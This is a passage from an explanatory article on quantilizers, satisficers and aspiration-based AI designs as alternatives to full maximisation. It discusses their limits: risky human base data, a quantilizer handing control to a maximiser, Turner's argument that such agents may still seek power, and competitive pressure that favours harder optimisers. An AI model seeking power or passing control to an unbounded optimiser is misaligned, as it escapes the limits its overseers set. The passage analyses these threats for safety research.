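Data from many people would include a wider range of actions, some of them malicious or careless, and a quantilizer could make those up to 1/q times as likely. People have also never had a very advanced AI's abilities, so actions that are harmless when a person tries them and fails might be disastrous when an AI succeeds. A low rate of disaster in human records therefore would not show that the AI's rate would be low.

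### Building a maximiser, or losing to one

A quantilizer could in principle hand its decisions to a maximiser. MIRI argues that maximising is an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If the base distribution γ gives handing over control a very low probability, the quantilizer will rarely do it. But programmers already use powerful optimisers for many tasks, so a base distribution drawn from their work might give that option a substantial probability.

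Turner argues that satisficers and quantilizers can have incentives to seek power, just as maximisers do. One of the developers of the aspiration-based designs agrees, but is not convinced that this applies to every agent that uses expected utility. He does not recommend satisficers or quantilizers, and thinks an AI should choose its plans by explicit safety criteria, not just at random. He presents aspirations as a possible ingredient of safe AI, not a complete solution.

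Competition is a harder problem for all these designs. If scores follow a bell curve, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets an average score 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while a rival that takes the best of a million options averages 4.86. A company that measures success by U will judge the rival's AI to be better, at least until the errors in U cause visible harm. Taylor proposed a variant that limits an AI's impact only within a chosen domain, which would let it search harder elsewhere. This would reduce the disadvantage, but designers would have to know in advance which domains need protection. Otherwise, developers would have to agree to limit how hard their AIs search, or governments would have to require it.
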